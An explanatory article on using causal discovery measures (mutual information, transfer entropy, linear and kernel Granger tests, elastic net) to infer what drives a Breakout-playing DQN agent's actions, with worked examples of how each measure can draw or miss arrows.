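# Inferring what drives a trained Atari agent's actions from its play: neural causal discovery compared with mutual information, transfer entropy and Granger tests

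## The question: what a record of play can say about why an agent acts

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics and machine learning that tries to work out from data which quantities influence which others. The data are often time series, which are measurements of several quantities at regular intervals, such as the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient. A program playing a video game also produces time series, because at every step one can record the positions of the ball and paddle, the points just scored and the button the program pressed. A causal discovery method turns this record into a diagram in which arrows represent influences. The arrows that end at the button are claims about why the program acts as it does.

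Wu, Breuel and colleagues (2020) put the question in this form in *Discovering Nonlinear Relations with Minimum Predictive Information Regularization*, which they presented at a machine learning workshop in 2019 and released as a paper the following January. They trained a program to play the Atari game Breakout, recorded about 45,000 steps of its play, and ran a new neural method and several older measures on the record. They hoped that finding such graphs might improve reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error from rewards, and imitation learning, in which it learns by copying an expert. They did not list explaining the program among their aims. In a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the same method, *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020), Wu asks "how can agents discover causality from observations?" There the agent is supposed to do the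 discovering. Using the graph to explain the agent is a further step, and a more demanding one, because an arrow that only marks a useful predictor may help a learner without showing what moves the agent.

### Breakout and the agent that plays it

Atari released Breakout in arcades in 1976 and for its 2600 home console in 1978. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball towards a wall of bricks at the top. The ball also bounces off the side walls. The player earns points for every brick the ball destroys and loses a life when the ball slips past the paddle. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, the reference page for a version commonly used in research, lists five lives and four actions: LEFT, RIGHT, FIRE (which serves the ball) and NOOP (which does nothing). The agent's reward is the points for each brick, which depend on the brick's colour.

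The agent in the Breakout study was a deep Q-network, or DQN, a design that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Its input is the last four screen frames, which the program shrinks to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is travelling. Its output is one number for each action. That number, written Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number and now and then, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. Training nudges each estimate towards

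r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is the factor that discounts the future.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) stresses that a DQN learns its joystick actions from raw pixels, without hand-crafted features. Its input is 28,224 brightness values, none of which is labelled as the ball's horizontal position, "ball-x". An analyst who records ball-x as a column of numbers has already chosen the terms for describing the agent, and the network may or may not work in those terms.

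### What the record looks like

A trajectory is a step-by-step record of the game variables, actions and rewards as an agent plays. Here is a short invented one. Each row gives the game's state and the action the agent takes in that state. Positions are in arbitrary units, and ball-y is the ball's height above the paddle.

| Step | ball-x | ball-y | paddle-x | bricks | reward | action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
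| 1 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 84 | 0 | NOOP |
| 2 | 66 | 100 | 60 | 83 | 1 | RIGHT |
| 3 | 72 | 90 | 68 | 83 | 0 | RIGHT |
| 4 | 78 | 80 | 76 | 83 | 0 | NOOP |
| 5 | 84 | 70 | 76 | 83 | 0 | RIGHT |
| 6 | 90 | 60 | 84 | 83 | 0 | RIGHT |

At step 2 the ball breaks a brick and turns back. The paddle shifts by 8 units after every RIGHT, so the effect of an action shows up one row later. Wu and colleagues wrote their own copy of Breakout so they could read these columns directly from the game.

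### Graphs, loops and interventions

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow for each influence. The arrow ball-x → action means that past values of ball-x influence the action. In a game, influence also runs the other way, because the action moves the paddle and the paddle changes the ball's path when the ball reaches it. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, DeepMind, 2020) breaks this loop into four dependencies. The state of the world depends on the previous state and the previous action, the agent's observation depends on the state of the world, its memory depends on its earlier memory and the new observation, and its action depends on its memory. Over time, the loop is a chain without cycles, in which ball-x at step 2 influences the action at step 2, which influences paddle-x at step 3, which influences ball-x some steps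 later. A cycle appears only when a single diagram combines all the time steps, and in that diagram ball-x → action and action → ball-x can both be true.

The loop lets an agent store information in the game. Déletang and colleagues placed agents in a maze where a grass or sand tile at the start showed which end of a later fork held the reward. One agent had an internal memory and the other had none, but both reached the correct end with a probability of about 0.98 or more. The experimenters then pushed each agent against the opposite wall halfway along. The agent with a memory still succeeded with probability 0.996. The agent without one succeeded with probability 0.107 after one kind of tile and 0.004 after the other, because it had been keeping track of the tile by walking along a particular wall. A paddle's position could store information in the same way, since it depends on the agent's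 earlier actions, which were responses to where the ball used to be.

That push was an intervention, which means setting a variable by hand while leaving the rest of the system alone, to see what changes. The probability of an action when somebody places the ball at 90 is usually written P(action | do(ball-x = 90)). It can differ from P(action | ball-x = 90), the probability of the action when the ball happens to be at 90.

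One reason for a difference is a hidden common cause, an unrecorded variable that influences two recorded ones and makes them look linked. Suppose we deleted both ball columns from the table. A fall in the number of bricks would still predict that the paddle will soon move, because the ball comes back down after breaking a brick and the agent has to return it. An unwary analyst would conclude that the number of bricks influences the action, and would draw the arrow bricks → action.

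Déletang and colleagues measured how much such a link can mislead. In another maze, the type of floor always matched the side on which a reward pill lay, because the unrecorded choice of maze determined both. Agent A had trained only in mazes of this kind, and agent B had trained in mazes with every combination of floor and side. With the pill on the left, both went left with probability 0.996, and their ordinary behaviour did not reveal the difference between them. When the experimenters moved the pill independently of the floor, this probability stayed at 0.996 for agent B but dropped to 0.536 for agent A. When they set the floor instead, agent A's choice almost always followed it, while agent B's stayed close to 50/50.

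The arithmetic behind the 0.536 is short. Write T for the end the agent chooses, R for the side of the pill and F for the floor. Then

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f).

The sum weights each floor by its overall share, here one half. Agent A goes left almost always on one floor and almost never on the other, so the result is near one half. Ordinary conditioning would weight each floor by how often it occurs with the pill on the left, and in the original mazes only one floor ever does. The formula therefore also requires cases with the pill on the left and the other floor, which the experimenters had to create because they never occur in those mazes.

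### Three things "ball-x drives the action" can mean

In a *predictive* sense, the sentence means that knowing ball-x helps predict the action. A trajectory is enough to check this. In a *computational* sense, it means that the ball's horizontal position, as shown in the pixels, affects the numbers inside the network. Checking this requires access to the network. In an *interventional* sense, it means that the agent would have acted differently if someone had moved the ball sideways and changed nothing else. Checking this requires the agent and a game that can be altered.

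These are three separate claims, and each can be true when another is false.

In a game without randomness, an agent could ignore the screen, play back a stored list of moves, and still keep the paddle under the ball from start to finish. Ball-x would then predict the moves very well without helping to produce them. The stored list would soon fail in the versions of Breakout, listed by the Farama Foundation, that have a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action whatever the agent picks. Real agents may come close to playing from a stored list. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined an agent that won over 95% of its games of Pong, a table-tennis game with one paddle on each side. It used saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that matter to a network's output. As the ball approached and the agent lined up its shot, the map showed little besides the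 agent's own paddle, and hardly any of the ball. The paper concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism.

The computational sense can also hold without the interventional one. A DQN estimates the future reward for each action, and when the ball is high up, its position may raise or lower all the estimates together. For example, moving the ball might change the estimates for LEFT, NOOP and RIGHT from 4.1, 4.3 and 4.0 to 5.1, 5.3 and 5.0. The ball's position affects the computation, but NOOP still has the highest estimate, so the agent does nothing in both cases.

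In the invented table, the paddle follows the ball. The agent presses RIGHT when the ball is more than 3 units to the right of the paddle, and LEFT when it is more than 3 units to the left. Ball-x drives the action in the interventional sense, since moving the ball 10 units to the right at step 4 would turn NOOP into RIGHT. But over a long game, ball-x alone would be a poor predictor, because the paddle has usually caught up and almost any ball position occurs with LEFT, RIGHT and NOOP. The gap between ball and paddle predicts the action, and calculating it requires both columns. Whether a variable "predicts" therefore depends on which other variables the analyst has recorded and uses alongside it.

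Worse, the agent may have learned to read an object that follows the ball instead of the ball itself. This happened in Pong, where the computer opponent's paddle constantly tracks the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that high-scoring agents failed even to catch the ball once the opponent's paddle was invisible. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents trained against an ever-tracking opponent might use its paddle as an extra sign of where the ball is. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that maps of the important screen regions highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play, even though the agent estimates the ball's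 height from the opponent's paddle.

So in Pong, the ball's height would predict the agent's action and the maps mark the ball as one of the objects that matter to the network, but the action still depended on the opponent's paddle. Hiding the opponent is imperfect evidence for this, because it produces a screen unlike any in training, and a network might fail for that reason alone. A gentler test leaves every object in view and freezes the opponent's paddle only while the ball is heading for the agent. Performance dropped there too, which is stronger evidence that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle.

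A trajectory alone can show what drives an agent's actions only in the predictive sense. Déletang and colleagues conclude that, at least in the cases they studied, only interventions could reveal the mechanism behind an agent's behaviour. Wu describes the method as a tool for exploratory discovery, which is a more modest claim than the word "causality" suggests. The method has a chance of working because causes come before their effects, so the order of steps in a record gives a clue to direction that unordered measurements lack.

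The clue is no help when two things change at once. Déletang and colleagues had a red and a blue agent step left or right at the same moment. One led and the other copied it, except for a random move 10% of the time. Watching them left the probability that blue was leading at exactly 0.5. Pushing red to the left and seeing blue go right raised it to 0.823. The same problem arises in Breakout, in the second row of the table, where the brick count falls and the reward arrives in the same step.

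## Why mutual information has no direction, and how transfer entropy and Granger tests add one

Wu and colleagues ran six existing measures on the Breakout record alongside their neural method: mutual information, transfer entropy, linear and kernel versions of the Granger test, elastic net, and a measure called "causal influence". Each gives a score to every possible arrow. How a measure treats time determines whether it can give different scores to ball-x → action and action → ball-x, and plain mutual information leaves time out.

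### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

*Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) describes entropy as the average number of bits the best possible code needs for each value. If a Breakout agent chooses NOOP half the time and LEFT and RIGHT a quarter of the time each, the best code uses one bit for NOOP and two for each of the others, so the action's entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

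Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

The fraction compares how often x and y occur together with how often they would if X and Y were independent. When they are independent, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the sum is 0. Equivalently, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known.

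Swapping X and Y changes p(x,y) to p(y,x), the probability of the same pair of events, and p(x)p(y) to p(y)p(x). The formula's value stays the same, so I(X;Y) = I(Y;X) for any two variables. Even with more data, the score alone cannot distinguish whether X influences Y, Y influences X, or a hidden common cause influences both.

The remaining uncertainties H(Y|X) and H(X|Y) do differ, but Schreiber points out that the difference is always H(Y) − H(X), so it doesn't indicate a direction of influence. If ball-x takes a hundred values and the action only three, the action will leave more uncertainty about the ball than the ball leaves about the action, simply because ball-x has more possible values.

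A coin makes this concrete. Let X be a coin that keeps its face with probability 0.9 at each step and turns over with probability 0.1. Let Y be a second coin that copies X one step later. A short run might look like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | H | H | H | T | T | T |
| Y | – | H | H | H | T | T |

One can think of X as a simplified ball that is in either the left or right half of the screen, and of Y as a paddle that follows it one step later. Influence runs only from X to Y, so manually switching Y to its other value would not change X.

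In the long run each coin shows heads half the time, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. At any one step, Y shows the face that X had a step earlier, and the two agree with probability 0.9. Two heads and two tails therefore have probability 0.45 each, and the two mixed pairs 0.05 each. If the coins were unrelated, all four would have probability 0.25. The mutual information is

I(X;Y) = 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits,

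and it is 0.531 bits in both directions.

The measures that follow all build on a version of this formula for somebody who already knows a third variable Z. Conditional mutual information is

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [ p(x,y|z) / (p(x|z) p(y|z)) ].

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y | Z), is also symmetric in X and Y. It is smaller than I(X;Y) when Z accounts for part of the link, but it can also be larger. For the ball-chasing agent in the invented Breakout record, ball-x alone gives almost no information about the action. Once paddle-x is known, ball-x nearly determines the action, so I(ball-x; action | paddle-x) is close to the full 1.5 bits.

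### What a time lag adds

The obvious fix is to compare the past of one variable with the present of the other. If X_t is the value of X at step t, the lagged mutual information for X → Y is I(X_{t−1}; Y_t), and for Y → X it is I(Y_{t−1}; X_t). The two quantities can differ because they involve different pairs of variables.

In the coin example, X → Y gets the highest possible score, 1 bit. Y_t equals X_{t−1}, so knowing X_{t−1} removes all uncertainty about Y_t.

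The score for Y → X ought to be zero. But Y_{t−1} is a copy of X_{t−2}, and X tends to keep its face. Two steps later X shows the same face if it stayed put twice or turned over twice, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The uncertainty that remains about X_t is

−0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18 = 0.680 bits,

so I(Y_{t−1}; X_t) = 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits. That is nearly a third of a bit for an influence that does not exist. The source of the trouble is X's own memory: X_{t−2} influences both Y_{t−1} and X_t, and so makes them look linked.

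An analyst could accept only the larger of the two scores. This gives the right answer for the coins, but it rules out in advance that two variables influence each other, as the ball and the paddle do in Breakout. The scores also get closer as X changes less often. If X keeps its face with probability 0.99, the false score rises to 0.860 bits against 1 bit for the true one, and estimation error in a finite record could easily hide the difference. Game records are full of slowly changing variables, since balls and paddles move a few units per step.

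Schreiber calls adding a lag an ad hoc way to give mutual information a direction, and shows that lagged mutual information can miss a real influence. He simulated a ring of 100 units in which each unit computed its next value from its own last value and that of its neighbour on one side, so influence could travel only one way round. For one update rule, when he recorded only whether each value was above or below one half, the lagged mutual information was zero in both directions.

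The lag also needs care in a game record, because a state and the action it prompts share a row. If the ball's position at step 5 prompts the action RIGHT, the analyst needs to shift the action column down by one row so that this position counts as part of the action's past. Otherwise, only older positions count, and they stand in for the one that prompted the action.

For the Breakout comparison, Wu and colleagues define their mutual information baseline with a lagged formula, which measures the information between the recent past of series j and the present of series i. They also say that the score for j → i equals the score for i → j, and they describe the resulting matrix as symmetric. In general, the formula and this claim cannot both be right. In the coin example, the lagged score is 1 bit in one direction and 0.320 bits in the other. With a single lag, the two scores would be equal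 if the record looked statistically the same when run backwards. A Breakout record does not, because bricks vanish during play and never come back one at a time.

Wu and colleagues more likely computed the same-time version, because it would give exact symmetry. The README for their public code, *Relation Learning With Minimum Predictive Information Regularization*, which Wu published under the account name tailintalent, names a script that contains the compared methods. It lists one of them as "Mutual information" but gives no formula. This matters for judging the comparison, because a same-time score could never have found a direction, whereas a lagged one would have been a weak but real competitor.

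### Transfer entropy

The false 0.320 bits consisted entirely of things that X's own past already told about X. Schreiber's remedy is to give credit only for what is new. Transfer entropy is the number of bits that the past of one series adds about the next value of another, given the latter's own past:

T(X→Y) = I(Y_t; X_{t−1} | Y_{t−1}) = H(Y_t | Y_{t−1}) − H(Y_t | Y_{t−1}, X_{t−1}).

Conditional mutual information is symmetric, but the roles here are not. One variable contributes its present and its past, the other only its past, and swapping X and Y changes which is which. Written out, transfer entropy is the average of

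log₂ [ p(y_t | y_{t−1}, x_{t−1}) / p(y_t | y_{t−1}) ],

the ratio between the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what then happened. One of them knew both pasts and the other only that of Y. Schreiber's general formula lets the forecasters look back k steps in the target series and l steps in the source. In practice, most people set l to 1 to save computation.

Start with X → Y. Successive values of Y are successive values of X, so a forecaster who knows only Y_{t−1} faces a coin that keeps its face with probability 0.9. The uncertainty is

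−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

A forecaster who also knows X_{t−1} knows Y_t for certain. The transfer entropy is 0.469 − 0 = 0.469 bits.

For Y → X, a forecaster who knows X_{t−1} again has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X_t. Adding Y_{t−1} only adds X_{t−2}, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty because the coin's next face depends only on its current one. The transfer entropy is therefore 0.469 − 0.469 = 0 bits.

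The false arrow has gone, but so has more than half of the true one. Both effects depend on how sluggish the coin is:

| Score in bits | X keeps its face with probability 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-time mutual information, either way | 0 | 0.531 | 0.919 |
| Lagged mutual information, X → Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lagged mutual information, Y → X | 0 | 0.320 | 0.860 |
| Transfer entropy, X → Y | 1 | 0.469 | 0.081 |
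| Transfer entropy, Y → X | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Y copies X perfectly in all three columns, yet transfer entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.081 bits because Y's own past increasingly predicts the value it will copy next. A low transfer entropy alone therefore cannot distinguish a weak influence from a predictable source.

Schreiber's simulations support the claim that transfer entropy adds direction. In the ring where lagged mutual information showed nothing, transfer entropy was positive along the true direction and zero the other way. When the coupling was weak, the positive value grew with the square of the coupling strength. With a more complicated rule, lagged mutual information was often positive in both directions, while transfer entropy against the true direction stayed consistent with zero at every coupling strength. At one strength, the ring settled into a regular alternation between two states,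 where mutual information was 1 bit and transfer entropy was zero. Schreiber considers zero correct because neighbours in a fixed rhythm pass no new information to each other.

Schreiber also applied both measures to real data, the breath and heart rates of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea, recorded twice a second. Mutual information with a half-second lag was almost the same in both directions. Transfer entropy was higher from heart to breath over a wide range of resolutions, which fits the observation that the patient seemed to breathe in bursts whenever the heart rate crossed a threshold. Schreiber adds that both signals could instead be responding to an outside trigger.

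With more than two series, somebody has to decide what else the forecasters know. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) distinguishes "apparent" transfer entropy, which conditions only on the target's own past, from "complete" transfer entropy, which conditions on the other sources too. Wu and colleagues used a version of the complete kind. For the arrow from series j to series i it is

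T(j→i) = I( x_t^{(i)} ; past of j | past of all the other series, including i ).

A third coin, Z, shows the difference. It copies Y one step later, so X affects Z only through Y. X_{t−1} adds 0.211 bits about Z_t if the forecasters know only Z_{t−1}, but nothing if they also know Y_{t−1}, which equals Z_t.

Schreiber mentions this kind of conditioning as an option for a known common driver, "if computationally feasible", and warns of "immense numerical problems" with many variables. For example, six series, each reduced to four possible values, have 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion, possible pasts over three steps. The Breakout record has about 45,000 steps, so hardly any of these pasts would occur even once.

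### Granger's definition and the linear test

Economists had reached a similar idea from another side. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had suggested in the 1950s that one series may count as a cause of another if it helps to predict it, and in 1969 the economist Clive Granger turned this into a test based on linear regression. By 1980 Granger had a general definition in terms of probabilities. In the form that Wu and colleagues give, X does not Granger-cause Y if

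P(Y_t | all recorded pasts) = P(Y_t | all recorded pasts except that of X).

X Granger-causes Y if X's past helps predict Y even when the pasts of Y and all other recorded variables are known. This is true exactly when the complete transfer entropy from X to Y is above zero, so in principle the two approaches always agree on whether there is an arrow. They differ in how they measure its strength and in what they assume. Both can be misled by an unrecorded common cause, which can make a useless variable look useful. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, add that a Granger arrow is not the same as a physical influence, which only an intervention can establish beyond doubt.

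The linear test fits two regressions, which are weighted sums of past values with the weights that make the squared errors smallest. One predicts Y_t from all the recorded pasts except that of X. The other may use the past of X as well. Each leaves an error e, or residual, at every step, and the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two residual variances:

F(X→Y) = ln [ var(e without X) / var(e with X) ].

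If X doesn't help the prediction, the ratio is 1 and F is 0. On a finite record, F is still nearly always slightly positive, because the regression can use even an irrelevant input to fit accidents of the data. When X is irrelevant and the sample is large, F follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a threshold. Barnett and colleagues knew of no such general result for transfer entropy, which is one reason its users turn to surrogate data, shuffled copies of a series that show what score arises when no link exists. Wu and colleagues used the log ratio itself as the score, without a threshold.

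The linear Granger test can be applied to the coins by coding heads as 1 and tails as −1. Each coin then has a variance of 1, and successive faces have a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Predicting Y_t from Y_{t−1} leaves a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Adding X_{t−1} as a predictor leaves no error, so F(X→Y) = ln(0.36/0), which is infinite. In the other direction, both regressions leave a variance of 0.36, so F(Y→X) = ln 1 = 0. The test finds the right direction, but its infinite score is very different from the transfer entropy of 0.469 bits.

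For one important class of data the two scores do match. Barnett and colleagues proved that if all the variables together follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to many variables), then F is exactly twice the transfer entropy. The proof is short. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance:

H = ½ ln(2πe · variance),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. The uncertainty that remains once the inputs of a regression are known has the same form, with the residual variance in place of the variance. Transfer entropy is the difference between two such remaining uncertainties. The constant 2πe cancels, and what is left is

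T(X→Y) = ½ ln [ var(e without X) / var(e with X) ] = ½ F(X→Y).

Suppose the past of X cuts the residual variance from 4 to 1. Then F = ln 4 = 1.386, and T is half of that, 0.693 nats, or 1 bit.

Because of this equivalence, results about Granger causality can also apply to transfer entropy, and vice versa. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) concludes that nonlinear Granger tests offer no advantage on Gaussian data, because linear regression already captures everything that transfer entropy measures. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses the equivalence to show that correlation lowers transfer entropy as well as the Granger score.

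A game record is far from Gaussian. The brick count goes down in steps, the reward is usually zero, and the action takes four values with no natural order. The equivalence fails even for the coins, where F is infinite instead of 0.65. Outside the Gaussian case, Barnett and colleagues report only that a nonzero Granger score implies a nonzero transfer entropy. The reverse fails whenever a weighted sum cannot capture the influence.

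### Kernel Granger

The ball-chasing agent's data have such a shape. Suppose the record stores NOOP as 0, RIGHT as 2 and LEFT as 3, and that, for simplicity, the gap between ball and paddle takes only the values −d, 0 and d. The agent presses LEFT at −d, nothing at 0 and RIGHT at d, so the recorded codes are 3, 0 and 2. With the button frequencies from before, the best straight line removes only 7% of the variance in the action column. A linear Granger test would barely detect the gap's influence, even though the gap completely determines the action.

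A regression that may also use the square of the gap fits all three points exactly. The record has no column for the gap, but

(ball-x − paddle-x)² = ball-x² − 2 · ball-x · paddle-x + paddle-x²,

so squares and products of the recorded columns are enough. Kernel Granger tests work on this principle. They run the linear test on a larger set of features that they derive from the inputs, and a mathematical shortcut, the kernel, spares them from writing the features down. Wu and colleagues used existing code from the method's developers with its default setting, a polynomial kernel of degree 2. This amounts to giving the regression every input, every square and every product of two inputs. Six series with three past steps each make 18 inputs and, with the squares and products, 189 features.

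The choice of kernel limits which influences the test can find. A kernel of degree 2 handles the chasing agent, but an agent that reacted only when the ball was in one narrow band of the screen would need a kernel that can fit more abrupt changes. Wu and colleagues give this limitation as a reason for using neural networks, which do not require choosing a kernel.

### Estimating bits from a finite record

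The coins' probabilities were known, but an analyst has to estimate them for a real record. The simplest way is to sort the values into boxes and count them, but Barnett and colleagues note that such estimates of transfer entropy frequently fail to converge to the correct value. Wu and colleagues used a method from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger's *Estimating Mutual Information* that replaces fixed boxes with distances between neighbouring points.

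Plot all N pairs of values, such as ball-x against paddle-x, as points on a plane. Around each point, draw the smallest rectangle that contains its k nearest neighbours. Then extend the rectangle upwards and downwards into a vertical strip and count the points in it, n_x, and do the same sideways to get n_y. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) gives the estimate as

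I ≈ ψ(k) − 1/k + ψ(N) − average of [ ψ(n_x) + ψ(n_y) ],

where ψ, the digamma function, is close to the natural logarithm. Apart from small corrections, each point thus contributes ln[ k · N / (n_x · n_y) ].

If the variables are unrelated, two strips with 70 out of 1,000 points each should share about 70 × 70 / 1,000 = 4.9 points. With k = 5, the rectangle holds 5 points, close to the expected number, so the logarithm is close to zero. If the strips hold only 20 points each and still share 5, the variables are related, and such a point contributes about log₂ 12.5, or 3.6 bits. The rectangles shrink where the data are dense, so the method has finer resolution there. Wu and colleagues set k to 5 for mutual information and to 3 for the conditional mutual information that transfer entropy needs.

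When several points have the same values, the distance to a near neighbour in this procedure is zero, and *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* warns of a significant bias unless the analyst adds a little noise or changes the variables. Breakout records contain many repeats because actions, brick counts and rewards take few values and often stay the same from one step to the next. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) addresses records like these, which mix positions with categories. Wu and colleagues mention only the standard method and no correction for repeats, so their mutual information and transfer entropy scores may contain an error unrelated to the game.

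### Elastic net and causal influence

Elastic net is a linear regression with a charge for using its inputs. It predicts the present value of one series from the pasts of all of them, and chooses the weights b that minimise

squared error + α · [ ρ Σ|b| + ½(1 − ρ) Σ b² ].

The sum of absolute weights pushes the weights of weak inputs to exactly zero, and the sum of squares keeps the weights stable when two inputs are nearly the same, such as the ball's positions at successive steps. Inputs with nonzero weights are the candidates for arrows. Wu and colleagues tried values of ρ between 0.5 and 0.99 and 200 values of α, and chose among them by how well the regression predicted parts of the record not used to fit it. As in the linear Granger test, direction comes from the lag and the target's own past, and the method misses nonlinear influences.

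"Causal influence" starts from a different question. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, assume that the causal graph is already known and ask how strong each arrow in it is. They treat an arrow as a wire. To measure X → Y, they cut the wire and feed the loose end with random values that occur as often as those of X but have no connection with anything else. The strength of the arrow is the difference this makes to the behaviour of the system:

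C(X→Y) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [ p(y|x,z) / Σ_x′ p(y|x′,z) p(x′) ],

where z stands for the other direct causes of Y. In the coin example there are none. With the wire intact, Y shows the face that X had with certainty. With the wire cut, it shows either face with probability 0.5. The strength is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, however sluggish X is.

Janzing and colleagues prove that this strength is always at least as large as the matching conditional mutual information. In the coin example, transfer entropy is 0.469 bits, and the difference is the 0.531 bits that Y's own last value already provides. Their most extreme case is a pair of series that copy each other perfectly at every step. Transfer entropy is zero in both directions because each series is fully predictable from its own past, yet changing either series would immediately change the other.

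However, the measure requires the graph that causal discovery is supposed to find. Wu and colleagues avoided this by training a neural network to predict each series from the pasts of all of them, cutting one input at a time, and using nearest neighbours to estimate the difference between the distributions before and after the cut. With 30 series and three past steps of each, every point in that comparison consists of 91 numbers. They attribute the measure's poor results in their tests to this high dimensionality.

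## When transfer entropy and Granger tests draw false arrows

The coin examples favored transfer entropy because the record held every relevant variable at every step, without errors. Wu and colleagues state similar conditions for their own setting: the record includes every common cause, the next value of each series depends only on the last few steps of the recorded series plus independent noise, and the rules that produce it never change. Their equations also exclude influences within a single step. A Breakout record violates several of these conditions, and each violation can add a false arrow or hide a real one.

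### A cause missing from the record

Let Z be a fair coin that somebody tosses afresh at every step but nobody records. X copies Z after one step and Y copies it after two:

X_t = Z_{t−1}, Y_t = Z_{t−2}.

Y_t therefore always equals X_{t−1}. Because the tosses are independent, Y's own past leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its next value, and knowing X_{t−1} removes all of it. The transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore 1 bit, the highest possible score, although turning X over by hand would never change Y. The score from Y to X is zero, so the false arrow looks like one-way influence. More data would not remove it, because 1 bit is the exact value and not an estimation error. A Breakout record that omits the ball can produce the false arrow bricks → action in the same way.

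The remedy is to record Z and condition on a long enough history of it. If the forecasters are given only Z_{t−1}, the false 1 bit remains, because Y_t depends on Z_{t−2}.

An analyst who suspects a hidden common cause but cannot record it can still estimate how strong it would have to be to produce the arrow. *Directed Brain–Body Graphs Across Timescales* (Alexandre and Finc, 2026) does this for Granger arrows between signals such as brain waves, breathing and heart rate. The method subtracts the source's fitted contribution from the target, then adds a simulated driver that reaches the source first and the target later. The arrow's robustness value is the strength of the weakest driver that restores the arrow to its original size. In simulations with a known graph, a true arrow had a higher robustness value than a false one with a probability of 0.80. Ranking arrows by size instead put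 the true one first with a probability of only 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

In real recordings, some brain–heart arrows appeared whether or not the model included breathing. By the same check, a hidden driver no stronger than breathing could have produced 49% of these arrows in sleep, and 94% and 79% in two sets of recordings from people who were awake. These figures may be too low, because the search covers only 20 kinds of driver, and a weaker driver of another kind might be enough to produce an arrow.

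### Too little history

One row of a Breakout record gives the ball's position but not its direction. Suppose ball-x is 84 and the ball moves 6 units per step, equally often left and right. Its next position is 78 or 90, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. A paddle that chases the ball usually trails behind it, so a paddle to the left of the ball suggests that the ball is moving right. If the analyst uses only one past step, paddle-x can add up to 1 bit of information about the ball's next position, even while the ball is in mid-air and the paddle cannot affect it. The last action gives a similar hint, because the agent mostly presses RIGHT when the ball is moving right.

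Two past values of ball-x give the ball's direction, so both mid-air scores fall to zero. The arrow from the paddle to the ball remains, correctly, because the paddle changes the ball's path when they meet. Too short a history would have inflated this arrow's score by adding a false mid-air effect to the real effect of contact.

Longer histories need more data, because each added step multiplies the number of possible pasts. Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid counting pasts, but *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* proves that, with a fixed number of samples, its own estimator's output shrinks to zero as conditioning variables are added, provided that they keep adding new uncertainty. An analyst who keeps lengthening the history to remove false arrows will therefore eventually lose true ones as well. Alexandre and Finc cover up to 16 seconds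 with a few numbers by keeping the eight most recent time windows at full resolution and averaging over older windows that double in width.

### Skipped frames and shared steps

The DQN of Mnih and colleagues chose a new action only on every fourth frame of most games, and it is tempting to record only those frames. This can rearrange the graph. Let X be a fair coin with a fresh toss on every frame, let Z copy X one frame later, and let Y copy Z one frame after that. The letters a, b and c stand for successive tosses of X, and dots for older ones:

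| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a | b | c |
| Z | · | a | b |
| Y | · | · | a |

A record of every frame gives the correct chain, X → Z → Y, with 1 bit for each arrow. Suppose the record is missing all the odd frames. At frame 2, Y equals the previous recorded value of X, while the previous recorded value of Z comes from an older toss and carries no information about that value of X. X → Y therefore scores 1 bit even when the forecasters also use Z. Both true arrows score zero because the values they depend on were on the missing frames. In the same way, the chain action → paddle-x → ball-x could appear as action → ball-x if the button press, the paddle's movement and the bounce all fall between two recorded frames.

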